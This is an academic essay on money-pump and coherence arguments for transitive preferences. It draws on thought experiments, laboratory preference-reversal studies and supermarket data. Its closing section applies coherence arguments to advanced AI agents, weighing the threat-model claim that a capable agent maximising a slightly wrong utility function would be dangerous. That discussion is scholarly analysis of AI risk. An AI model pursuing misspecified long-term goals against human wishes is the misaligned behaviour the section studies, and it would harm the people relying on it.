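Broome's reply is stronger than this suggests. An offer can make someone worse off if they care about what they refuse, and Maurice does. He can also avoid the loss by looking ahead. If he knows that the mountains will be offered last, he can see that buying a day at home would only lead him to pay for the mountains. He prefers Rome to the mountains, so he pays £1 for Rome and declines to trade further.

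The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on him either. Suppose he starts at home and is offered, in order, the chance to pay £1 to end the offers, a trip to Rome, and a mountaineering trip. If he refuses the first offer, he will take Rome, because he prefers it to the mountains. If ending the offers is cowardly, he refuses to pay and goes to Rome. If it isn't, he pays £1 to stay at home without being a coward. Even then, he hasn't paid for something he could have kept for nothing, because refusing every offer would have left him at home as a coward, which is the outcome he likes least.

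This defends Maurice, but it also confirms Filipović's main point. To decide whether he has lost anything, we first had to know that his two days at home are different outcomes, which we can't learn from the money pump.

### Goods for trading and reasons for caring

Filipović objects that money pumps support transitivity only when outcomes are described coarsely, and that transitivity then has many exceptions. People can trade coarsely described outcomes, such as a trip to Rome or a day at home, so money pumps work. But reasonable people like Maurice have intransitive preferences among these outcomes. Describing outcomes more finely saves the axiom, but nobody can trade "home instead of Rome" for a mountaineering trip, so the money pump fails.

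In *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* (2023), Filipović had earlier used this conflict against Mamou's proposal that a description should include everything relevant to the agent. Humeans can either accept Broome's view that reason limits what we may prefer or give up money pumps as a way of justifying the axioms, and Filipović thinks neither option is good for them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a case where the same conflict arises. Suppose someone prefers a moderately happy child to no child, and no child to a very happy child who needs a very expensive operation. But if they have a moderately happy child and the operation is available, they think they are obliged to pay for it, and prefer to do so. They believe no operation exists, so they pay to become pregnant. They then learn that it does exist and pay to sign up for it. Finally, they learn that the pregnancy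 hasn't begun, and pay to avoid becoming pregnant.

They have paid three times to return to having no child, but it isn't clear that they were irrational at any point. A defender of transitivity can say that having a child while refusing the operation is a different outcome when it breaks an obligation than when it doesn't. Carlsmith imagines an opponent replying that the defender will keep reinterpreting such cases until transitivity constrains preferences only when the defender wants it to.

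The dilemma leaves out descriptions between the two extremes, such as Gustafsson's "home without being a coward". These can be detailed enough to respect Maurice's reasons but still general enough that a trader can sometimes offer what they describe. Choosing them is difficult because Gustafsson needs a rule about which differences a rational person may care about.

This difficulty doesn't arise for Mr. S., because he cares about rank and salary, and a dean can trade both. The money pump is therefore a good argument against his cyclic preferences. The argument weakens as people care more about things that nobody can separate from the choice in which they arise.

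### Whether an incoherent person can lose

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has asked whether an incoherent agent has any reason to become coherent. Losing money for nothing is bad for someone with consistent preferences, but someone with circular preferences reaches the same loss through several trades that they thought were improvements. It is unclear why they should change their preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

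In premises, the charge is:

1. An outcome is a loss for someone only if, by their own preferences, it is worse than something they could have kept.
2. Mr. S. prefers A⁻ to B, B to C, and C to A.
3. So, by his own preferences, A⁻ is better than A as well as worse.
4. So he has no more reason to regret paying than to be glad of it.

The step from 2 to 3 fails. When Mr. S. compares A with A⁻ directly, he prefers A, and nothing in his preferences reverses this comparison. The chain through B and C would put A⁻ above A only if his preferences were transitive. To defend himself with the chain, he would have to accept transitivity, which his cyclic preferences violate. If he rejects transitivity, only the direct comparison remains, and by that comparison he has lost $20.

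In the discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a contributor objects that someone caught in a money pump gains from every trade, since otherwise they wouldn't make it. The reply is that the trader gives up each gain at the next trade and ends with less than they started with.

The argument that inconsistency spreads to everything a person values also assumes transitivity, this time for indifference. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If their indifference is transitive, they must be indifferent between $1 and $2 and, after enough such steps, between any two sums of money. If it isn't, they can be inconsistent about apples and still prefer $2 to $1.

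The reply works only where the person ends up with a worse version of what they could have kept. In one scheme Gustafsson discusses, Mr. S. chooses among all three posts and then pays to switch again. If he starts with A, he may finish with C⁻, the assistant post with a little less money, which he prefers to A. He could have had C without paying, but he hasn't paid for the post he started with, so Gustafsson doesn't count this as exploitation. Gustafsson also denies that choosing a worse version of an available option is always a sign of irrationality, because clearly rational people can do so when the series of offers is infinite.

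Carlsmith gives a stronger version of Grace's question by granting that the loss is real and asking what Mr. S. should have done instead. Mr. S. prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, so whether he keeps A, stops at C, or stops at B, he goes against one of his preferences. He therefore has to give up something he cares about to avoid the loss, although defenders of coherence often describe coherence as free money.

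Removing a cycle from one's preferences can require a much greater sacrifice than it does in a choice of jobs. Many people would prefer a population of very happy people to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. They may also accept that it is an improvement to add people with worthwhile lives while making everyone else happier, or to share welfare more equally while raising the total. Repeating these improvements leads from the first population to the second, so their preferences form a cycle. To break it, they must give up a conviction that may matter to them far more than a dollar.

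Carlsmith also thinks the language of incentives is out of place here. Mr. S. has no single utility function, so we can't use one to show him that he would get more utility by becoming coherent. He could become any of several coherent people, who would rank the three posts differently, and the prospect of saving $20 doesn't determine which one he should become.

In the money pump, comparing A with A⁻ therefore shows only that his preferences, taken together, lead him to a result he dislikes. It doesn't show that he has most reason to change them, or which one he should change. Similarly, when beliefs contradict each other, we can know that at least one is false without knowing which.

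### Coherence relative to what a person cares about

One defence of coherence accepts that it depends on a prior account of outcomes but denies that this is a fault, because logical validity similarly depends on what sentences mean. Take the argument that nothing is better than a long and happy life, a dry biscuit is better than nothing, and so a dry biscuit is better than a long and happy life. To see why it fails, we have to know that "nothing" means something different in each premise. But nobody concludes from this that validity is circular or empty.

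On this view, transitivity is a conditional requirement. If a person treats A, B and C as the same outcomes in every choice, they should not prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mr. S. meets the condition, and so does Herb if he cares only about his returns. The requirement forbids their preferences, so it isn't empty. Maurice doesn't meet the condition, so his choices don't violate the requirement.

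One weakness of the comparison is that we can usually learn what a speaker means from how other people use the same words, whereas our best evidence of what someone cares about is often their own choices. If we assume from the start that those choices are consistent, we will always find a description that makes them so. The defence therefore needs other evidence, such as how the person explains a choice, or whether they change their mind once they notice that their preferences are circular.

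The defence also achieves less than the arguments originally aimed for. It gives us no grounds to criticise a person who really does care about what else was on offer, however silly the reason. Filipović would add that money pumps can't always support it, because some outcomes that matter to people can't be traded. But people can still break the requirement that remains, and we can apply it without assuming our conclusion.

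### Exploitability as a symptom

Some defenders of money pumps, like many defenders of Dutch books, treat the loss as only a sign of a deeper fault. David Lewis described the fault behind a Dutch book as holding "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction" (quoted in Levy 2014, *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*).

Circular preferences are harder to describe this way. Someone who would pay 60 cents for a pair of bets and sell the equivalent single bet for 50 cents has put two prices on the same thing, but Mr. S. compares each pair of posts only once. Carlsmith points out that nobody can both prefer A to B and not prefer A to B, but someone can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A defender of transitivity still has to show why circular preferences are contradictory.

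Whichever of A, B and C Mr. S. takes, he prefers one of the others. Davidson and colleagues made this point without any trades, and Gustafsson returned to it in 2013. Because it involves no trader, it also answers the objection that Mr. S. could anticipate the trader's offers.

Levy replies that preferences between pairs needn't settle a choice among three. Maurice can choose Rome when all three options are available, because he thinks going there instead of the mountains is cultured. Gustafsson's version requires the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, which forbids anyone who has ever chosen A when B was available to choose B when A is available. Maurice breaks this principle by choosing Rome, and he has good reason to.

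Levy extends the reply to people who, unlike Maurice, have no good reason to treat C offered with A differently from C offered with B. He argues that they may still regard C differently when it is offered with both. This part is less convincing, because if C's value is the same whether the single alternative is A or B, we need some explanation of why offering both should change it.

Carlsmith gives an example that avoids choices among three options. Someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives an equal chance of apples or pears, and another gives an equal chance of oranges or grapes. The first lottery seems better if we compare apples with oranges and pears with grapes, but the second seems better if we compare grapes with apples and oranges with pears. This is much closer to what Lewis had in mind, because the person has two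 opposite opinions about one choice.

The contradiction depends on the principle that one lottery is better than another if we can match each of its prizes with a worse prize that has the same probability in the other. A person with circular preferences could reject this principle, but it is plausible, and rejecting it leaves them without an obvious way to choose under uncertainty.

Even as a symptom of irrationality, exploitability isn't always reliable. *Money Pump with Foresight* questions whether being exploitable must prove that an agent is irrational. It compares circular preferences with violations of Reflection, and those violations can be reasonable, as in the case of the ten drinks.

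Brian Hedden makes a similar point with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Two rational players can therefore end up with a result that both like less than the one they would have reached by cooperating. Gustafsson replies that the players are in this position only because they want different things. Mr. S. has the same preferences at every offer and knows what he chose earlier, so his present and future selves should be able to do better.

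### Coherence as a condition for having preferences

A third defence holds that a person must be largely coherent to have beliefs and preferences at all. Ramsey thought that having a definite degree of belief already involved some consistency, such as being willing to bet at the same odds whatever the stake. Davidson, who had helped to invent Mr. S., later argued that we can't say what people want unless their attitudes mostly fit together, just as we can't say how long things are unless "longer than" is transitive. Lewis held that, when we interpret someone, we should look for beliefs and desires that give them good reasons for what they do.

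AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* suggests that it may be misleading to call incoherent attitudes "preferences", since together they don't rank outcomes from better to worse. If this is right, it is a mistake to ask what a completely incoherent agent would gain by reforming its preferences, because it would have none.

Taken strictly, however, the defence implies that nobody could have circular preferences, which would make it pointless to tell people to avoid them. Christensen raised the same difficulty about defining credences by betting behaviour. Davidson's position is more moderate. It requires only that most of a person's attitudes fit together, so it doesn't explain what is wrong with a single circle of preferences. Mr. S., for example, favours prestige until the difference in salary becomes too large. We can understand each of his three preferences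 and predict all of his choices between pairs.

AI Impacts points out that a series of actions isn't coherent just because an interpreter can explain it that way, since coherence arguments concern the agent's inner preferences as well as its behaviour.

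## Whether people with inconsistent preferences are exploited

The money-pump argument requires only that someone could take money from a person with circular preferences, not that anyone does. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for articles on transitivity that mentioned money pumps or Dutch books, and found 107. None reported a person being repeatedly exploited through circular choices among three or more options.

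They were looking for more than the argument requires, since Gustafsson counts a single payment as enough. Most of the experiments in which researchers did take money from people also tested a different inconsistency, between the options people choose and the prices they put on them.

### Trading against people in the laboratory

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each one. One of their pairs was:

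- **Safer bet:** a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

Arkes and colleagues explain how a trader could exploit someone who prefers one bet but puts a higher price on another. Suppose a woman prefers a safer bet to a long shot, but says she would sell a ticket for the safer bet for $3 and a ticket for the long shot for $5. The trader sells her the long shot for $5, exchanges it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and then buys the safer bet back for $3. She now has no ticket and is $2 poorer.

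The first trade assumes that she will pay $5 for a ticket because she wouldn't sell it for less. But people often ask much more for something they own than they would pay to get it. If she would pay only $3 for the long shot, she can refuse the first trade, and the scheme fails. The scheme works only if she treats a ticket as the same outcome whether she is choosing, buying or selling it.

Of 1,036 articles that Arkes and colleagues found on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, only four tested whether the reversals cost people money. The earliest was *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985). Reversals were already infrequent, and trading against participants didn't make them less common, but it cut the average cost of each one by 39 per cent. Since the cost depends on the gap between a participant's two prices, participants seem to have narrowed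 that gap without removing the inconsistency.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, found a much larger effect. They compelled participants with inconsistent choices and prices to make a cycle of trades that lost them money. With trading limited to two transactions, reversals fell from 39 to 5. In a group with no limit, they fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. Participants who had lost money on one set of bets also avoided reversals on new ones.

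The other two experiments had similar results. In Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), the reversal rate started at 33 per cent, halved after three rounds of trading and was below 5 per cent after nine. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that only 2 of 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds.

These participants may not have had circular preferences to begin with. The woman in the example seems to prefer the safer bet to the long shot, to value the long shot at $5, to prefer $5 to $3, and to value the safer bet at $3. These preferences are circular if her prices express what the tickets are worth to her. But Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that intransitivity can't adequately explain the reversals. The main cause is that people value bets differently when they price them than when they choose between them, and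 in particular that they overprice long shots.

Some reversals may be mistakes. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalysed earlier experiments and found that when participants had a financial reason to state their true prices, stable preferences with some random error explained the results as well as any model could. A trader who profits from random errors is exploiting carelessness, whereas the money-pump argument is about inconsistent preferences.

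People don't seem to learn the same lesson in ordinary markets. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, had people trade repeatedly in a market where nobody set out to exploit their inconsistencies. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not become less common.

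Cox and Grether had earlier found in an experiment that reversals declined over five rounds of auctions. Loomes and colleagues suggest how this could happen without anyone correcting a mistake. In the type of auction that Cox and Grether used, the market price is lower than most sellers' asking prices. Sellers who are unsure what a bet is worth may lower their asking price towards the market price. Because people are less sure how to price a long shot, its price falls most, and some reversals disappear.

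### Measuring exploitability from purchases

Economists can also estimate how much a trader could have made from someone's ordinary shopping. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give an example with two goods, which we can call soup and ice cream:

| Visit | Price of soup | Price of ice cream | Household buys | Cost | Cost of the other visit's basket |
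|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2 | $1 | 2 soup, 1 ice cream | $5 | $4 |
| Second | $1 | $2 | 1 soup, 2 ice cream | $5 | $4 |

On each visit, the household could have bought the other basket for a dollar less. Its first purchase suggests that it prefers the basket with more soup, and its second suggests the opposite. The two purchases violate the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference.

A trader who knew what the household would buy could sell it each basket for $5 and, on the same visit, buy the other basket for $4. After both visits, the trader would have the same stock as before and a profit of $2.

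In general, if a household buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, the trader's profit is

p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x),

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, divide this by what the household spent on the two baskets to get a money pump index. In the example, the index is 2/10, or 20 per cent.

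They calculated the index for 494 households that shopped at four supermarkets in a large city in the American Midwest between June 1991 and June 1993. The records cover about 103,000 purchases, nearly all of them food. Over the two years, 395 of the households violated the Weak Axiom at least once. But the amounts were small, averaging about 6 per cent of spending, or $12.80 a month for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. Older, poorer, smaller and less educated households had higher scores.

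No trader took this money. Echenique and colleagues describe the trader as fictional and use the index only to measure how serious an inconsistency is. Even 6 per cent may overstate the inconsistency, because they used shelf prices although some shoppers had coupons. They found that price errors as large as the typical coupon discount could account for every violation. They had to assume errors a fifth as large before their test rejected consistency in about 5 per cent of cases, though the test is cautious and tends to miss real inconsistencies.

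The number of violations is also hard to interpret. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their spending at random, only three or four out of 494 were inconsistent. So a household that breaks the axiom isn't necessarily choosing more carelessly than one that obeys it.

For the calculation, they had to decide which purchases counted as the same good. They combined all sizes of a brand within a food category and added up each household's purchases over four-week periods. A large jar of coffee and several small ones of the same brand therefore count as different amounts of the same good, and a jar bought for guests counts as the same good as one bought for breakfast. This grouping can make purchases look inconsistent when the household had a reason to distinguish them.

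Purchases over 26 periods can form about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so they checked only cycles of up to four periods. In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues proved that the average index is hard to compute for large data sets. This may matter little in practice, since cycles of three and four periods added only one household to the 395.

### When wants change between visits

Suppose the household in the table made its first visit in January and its second in July. It wanted soup in winter and ice cream in summer, and it paid a little more to have each in season. The index is still 20 per cent. The household could have had the same food for $8 instead of $10, but only by eating most of its ice cream in January.

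The $2 is a loss only if ice cream in January and ice cream in July are the same outcome. If they are different outcomes, the household's preferences aren't inconsistent. Davidson and colleagues gave this reply to the objection about changing tastes in 1955, but a supermarket's records don't show whether it applies here.

Echenique and colleagues show that any household whose wants differ between two occasions can look exploitable after even a tiny change in prices, provided that prices rise for the goods it now wants more. The more its wants change, the more a trader could make from it. They therefore take the small amounts in their data as evidence that most households' preferences were stable.

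That inference depends on how prices moved. If soup had cost $1 in January and $2 in July, and ice cream the reverse, the household's baskets would have cost $4 each and the alternatives $5. The index would have shown no inconsistency, even though the household's wants had changed just as much.

Echenique and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing ice cream with all other food. The average index was 1.52 per cent between summer and winter, and 2.16 per cent between winter and spring, two seasons in which demand for ice cream should differ less. They found no sign of seasonal preferences, but noted that in earlier research groceries were often cheaper when demand for them was highest. Such prices would hide a change in what people want, as in the example.

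A newer measure is also sensitive to changes in income. Lanier and colleagues define the total money pump as the most a trader could make by supplying all of a household's purchases in a different order. Suppose a household buys one jar of coffee at $1 in a month when money is short, and two jars at $2 each the next month, after payday. It spent $5, but could have bought the three jars for $4 by buying two in the first month and one in the second, so the total money pump is $1.

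This isn't a violation under the earlier index, because two jars would have cost more than the household spent in the first month. The new measure includes it because a dollar is treated as worth the same in both months. Lanier and colleagues prove that the total money pump equals the smallest amount the household could have overpaid for the satisfaction it got, if its wants stayed the same and it could move money freely between months. A household that couldn't borrow couldn't have saved the dollar.

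### Costs without a trader

Arkes and colleagues also looked for evidence that inconsistency harms people even when nobody trades against them. Hundreds of experiments show that people choose differently depending on whether the same options are presented as gains or losses, but the only signs of harm came from a few negotiation exercises, some of which counted towards business students' grades. Another 200 publications were about people who change their minds between two options when a third becomes available, and none measured any harm.

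They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, but only one held up on closer inspection. In that experiment, by Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004), people divided hypothetical money between bets as if two things were more likely to be true together than one of them was alone. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar result with real payoffs in 1983. Someone who bets on "A and B" when they could have bet on A for the same prize lowers their chance of winning, so this comes close to showing a real loss.

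Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied the decision whether to have a PSA test for prostate cancer. They asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, how common the disease is and how reliable the test is, and checked whether each person's answers were consistent with the laws of probability. Consistency was not correlated with accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The researchers found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to economic loss.

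In one experiment, Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011) gave more than 800 people 72 problems. Those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average than consistent participants, even after the researchers allowed for income, success at school and attitudes to risk. But the comparison counts only money, so it doesn't show that the consistent participants got less of what they wanted.

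Arkes and colleagues warn that inconsistent preferences may still harm people, despite the lack of evidence. Many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, and others may have looked for it, found nothing and been unable to publish.

### Two readings of why people stop trading

Filipović concludes from the review that the practical significance of money pumps is "limited at best". He accepts that the findings don't disprove the arguments. But the arguments are supposed to tell people how to act, and people who are unlikely to meet a trader who could exploit them have little reason to worry about it.

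The opposite reading follows from Gustafsson's point that a money-pump argument has succeeded if people must give up circular preferences to avoid paying. On this view, a participant who loses money and then changes their answers has accepted the argument's lesson, and the rarity of money pumps is unsurprising.

The experiments only partly support this. Chu and Chu's participants couldn't refuse to trade, so the only way to stop losing money was to give different answers. They might have learned which answers avoided losses without changing their minds about the bets.

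Some evidence suggests that participants really changed their minds. In the 2003 experiment by Cherry and colleagues, those who had lost money also became more consistent in hypothetical choices about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, even though nobody could exploit them in those choices. They did this mostly by lowering their prices for the long shots, whose overpricing Tversky and colleagues had identified as the main source of the inconsistency.

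Outside the laboratory, people can usually refuse offers that would exploit them. Loomes and colleagues point out that open money pumping is rare except in confidence tricks, and that people probably protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email. Someone who deletes such an email avoids exploitation without changing their preferences. This supports Filipović's view that exploitation is a minor practical concern, but it doesn't show that people have accepted Gustafsson's argument.

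The participants who revised their answers wanted money and had little reason to care how they got a ticket. Someone like Maurice, who cares about what he turns down, might respond to a loss by looking further ahead rather than by changing his preferences.

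## What coherence arguments predict about artificial agents

People rarely meet a trader who sets out to exploit them, but an agent can waste things it values without any trader. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this point to predict how very capable artificial agents will behave. *There are no coherence theorems*, an article critical of such predictions, sets out the usual argument:

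1. If we can't represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some other available strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

Thornley and Petersen object to the first premise, arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid such losses. The conclusion may also be uninformative. Many people who worry about AI think a powerful agent would be dangerous if it maximised a utility function even slightly different from what humans want. The argument supports this worry only if "maximising expected utility" rules out some ways of behaving.

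### Waste without a trader

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a money pump about three pizza toppings, in which someone with circular preferences pays a penny and ends up with the slice they started with. Any of the six consistent rankings would have prevented this loss, and the argument doesn't favour one over another.

His next example has no obvious circle. Alice makes three trades:

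| Trade | Apples afterwards | Oranges afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 1 |
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

If she had refused every trade, she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most two. Yudkowsky argues that whenever no fixed exchange rate explains someone's trades, they could have rearranged the trades to get more fruit.

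He applies this to a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Robert can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he saves fewer lives for more money than if he had done the reverse. To avoid such mistakes, he has to act roughly as if he had put a single price on a life, such as $500,000, and bought everything that saved lives for less. He doesn't need to have a number in mind. If every option costs either less than $500,000 per life or more than $600,000, any price in between fits his choices.

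But Robert might value a ten-year-old's life more than a 70-year-old's. Then we can't criticise him just for saving fewer people in total, only for failing to save more people of one age when he could have done so without saving fewer of the other. Yudkowsky accepts that logic doesn't make all apples equally valuable. If Alice's eight apples were sour and the five she got back were ripe, she may have done well. The argument applies only once we know which apples, or which lives, the agent treats as the same.

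Yudkowsky expects a very capable agent to correct any waste obvious enough for humans to notice. He doesn't predict perfect coherence, which is usually too hard to compute. But if the agent still has some circular behavior too complicated for it to detect, we won't detect it either, so the agent will look coherent to us.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does next, given everything that has happened so far. For any policy, we can define

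U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets a utility of 1 at every step by following its policy and less by following any other, so we can describe it as an expected utility maximiser. The same formula works for an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A", and for one that follows a randomly generated list of instructions. If we know only what an agent did, we can use a simpler function, which gives 1 to the history that happened and 0 to every other history.

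The formula needs a small correction if the agent can end its own history. Suppose its policy is to switch itself off at the third step, for a total utility of 3. If it deviated at that step and then followed the policy for ten more, it would get 2 + 10 = 12, so switching off wouldn't maximise its utility. We can fix this by giving no further utility after the first deviation, so the agent that deviates gets only 2.

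This is the emptiness problem again, except that outcomes are described by everything that has happened instead of by the rejected alternative. None of Shah's three agents seems to have a goal, and there is no particular way to exploit them. It is hard to say that the twitching robot even has preferences. Shah also thinks such a robot could be intelligent. It might contain an accurate model of the world and know how to change it, but never use this knowledge to decide what to do. So we can't infer that an agent has goals from its being intelligent and coherent.

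Small errors in a utility function aren't always disastrous. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and someone accidentally assigns 1 to a history in which you needlessly stub your toe. The worst result is a sore toe. Shah thinks the worry about small errors makes sense when they concern something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences are real. But that worry is about agents with goals, and coherence doesn't show that an agent has goals.

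Shah agrees that nobody would deliberately build a superintelligent machine just to have it twitch. But this is a fact about why people build machines, so anyone who relies on it adds a premise to the argument.

One critic objected that we can often find out what a system would do in other situations, and that its behaviour across all of them may not fit any sensible utility function. Shah agreed that with this information, calling something an expected utility maximiser is not an empty description. But his formula already covers what the agent would do after every possible history, so listing more of its actions isn't enough. We also need to know when two situations offer it the same outcomes.

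The critic's example was a bacterium looking for food. It has limited energy, so it will find less food if it wastes some by swimming in circles. Shah accepted that in cases like this it is often obvious what counts as a resource and what the resource is for, and that coherence arguments then have real content. He was objecting to the more abstract argument that a system must be dangerous merely because it is intelligent. That argument still needs an assumption about what the system values.

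### Ngo on states and histories

One way to supply the assumption is to say that agents care about how the world is, not about how it got there. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo examined this proposal in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), where he contrasts two lists of outcomes. On the first list, an outcome is a state of the whole world at a single moment. (Here a state includes the results of what the agent does, whereas Savage used "state" for something outside the agent's control.) On the second, an outcome is a history of the world from beginning to end.

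If an agent cares only about states, the value of being in a state s is

V(s) = u(s) + the expected value of the best course of action from s,

where u(s) is a fixed value for the state itself. Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If it cares only about which city it is in and how much money it has, it would do better to stay in the best of the three cities. If all three are equally good, it should stay where it is and save $150. Either way, its behaviour is incoherent.

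If outcomes are complete histories, the agent may like round trips. Katja Grace, explaining Shah's argument in an article for AI Impacts, gives the example of a traveller who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home. The airline could call this a money pump, but the traveller isn't worried, because they wanted to spend some time in Paris.

Ngo argues that many reasonable goals concern histories. An author might want at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any one year may contain no reliable record of earlier readers, so no single state is enough to determine whether the author has succeeded. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest. No coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states rather than histories.

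Limiting outcomes to states doesn't solve the problem, because nobody returns to exactly the same state. After the trip to Berkeley, the traveller is older, perhaps sunburnt, and has new memories. When someone refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later, we ignore such differences and call the person inconsistent. But the person accepting the second offer remembers refusing the first, and the axioms don't prevent an agent from caring about that. Such differences can also matter for ordinary reasons, as when a scout returns to camp with a map.

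Ngo soon revised his original definitions, which revealed two more difficulties. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being incoherent. And if we don't know what an agent believes, we can usually find some strange belief that makes sense of its behaviour. For example, the agent on the round trip might have left each city because it thought the city was about to flood.

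To exclude total indifference and bizarre beliefs, we have to decide which preferences and beliefs are reasonable. Ngo concludes that capable agents will look coherent only if we classify outcomes by the features humans consider important. He would prefer to ask directly whether an agent is goal-directed, a question that plainly requires judgement.

### Shirts for next Monday

Contributors to an online discussion of money pumps also disagreed about whether preferences are over states or histories. One argued that preferences, strictly speaking, are about complete histories, although we can ignore any details the agent doesn't care about. Another replied that this would make money-pump arguments nonsense, since they assume that an agent makes several choices based on unchanging preferences. The second contributor added that it would make the theory useless in practice, because nobody chooses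 between two complete histories.

The first contributor answered with an example. Suppose you prefer a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and you pay $1 to swap every Saturday and Monday. You keep paying to return to a shirt you had before, but nobody is exploiting you, because each payment gets you the shirt you want that day.

Now suppose your preferences about next Monday also run in a circle, so that you prefer yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. You hold a ticket for a red shirt.

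| Ticket you hold | Ticket you accept | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Red shirt next Monday | Yellow shirt next Monday | Free |
| Yellow shirt next Monday | Green shirt next Monday | Free |
| Green shirt next Monday | Red shirt next Monday | $1 |

On Monday you wear the red shirt you would have worn anyway, and you are $1 poorer. Your tastes might vary from day to day, but that can't explain the loss, because all three tickets are for the same day. If you care only about your money and the colour of your shirt each day, you end up with a history you like less than one you could have had.

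The tickets work because the trades happen at a different time from the thing you care about. A trader could use the same method on someone who likes round trips, by offering tickets for trips next year. This answers the objection that people with preferences about histories can never lose anything to a money pump. But like other money pumps, it assumes that the trades themselves don't matter to you.

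### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell's *A simple toy coherence theorem* describes a setting in which expected utility maximisation does rule out some behaviour. An agent moves from state to state, choosing each action based only on the time and its current state. Each action has one certain result, and only the final state has any value.

For example, imagine a robot that can be in a kitchen, a hall or a garden. Every minute, it can stay where it is or move to either of the other places, and only its location at noon matters. Its policy is always to stay put.

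A robot that can move between a kitchen, a garden and a hall might always stay where it starts. If it starts in the kitchen, it stays there even though it could go to the garden, so this policy is best only if the kitchen is at least as good as the garden. If it starts in the garden, it stays there too, so the garden must be at least as good as the kitchen. The two must therefore be equally good. The same reasoning applies to the hall, so staying put is the best policy only if it makes no difference where the robot ends up. By contrast, a robot that always goes to the garden could be maximising a utility function that ranks the garden first.

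To extend this to other cases, Wentworth and Lorell work backwards from the end. The value of being in state s at time t is the value of the best state the agent can reach next:

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1), over every state s′ reachable from s.

Suppose the agent moves from one state to A when it could have moved to B, and from another state, at the same time of day, it moves to B when it could have moved to A. If both moves are optimal, A and B must have the same value at that time, so the final states the agent would reach from them must be equally good. If such equalities link all the final states, directly or through other final states, the policy can be optimal only for an agent that doesn't care how things end. If some final states remain unlinked, the policy is also optimal for some other set of values.

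This result requires knowing what the robot would do from different starting points. If we saw it only once, sitting in the kitchen until noon, we could suppose that it liked the kitchen.

We also need the rule that only the final state has value, which Wentworth and Lorell call "load-bearing". If we could also assign a value to what the robot does each minute, we could give it a large reward for staying put, and its policy would be optimal. The rule also prevents the robot from caring about finishing where it started, because "in the kitchen, having started there" and "in the kitchen, having started in the garden" are the same final state. The theorem therefore avoids Shah's objection by including the assumption he said we would need.

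Wentworth and Lorell think that to understand coherence in general, we should first choose what the utility function can be about, and then ask whether the agent's behaviour maximises one of that kind. They expect coherence to tell us most about agents that act now to bring about something much later. If an agent's behaviour fits no goal about the distant future, any goals it is pursuing must be mainly short-term. That is a useful test for long-term goals, but the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to have them.

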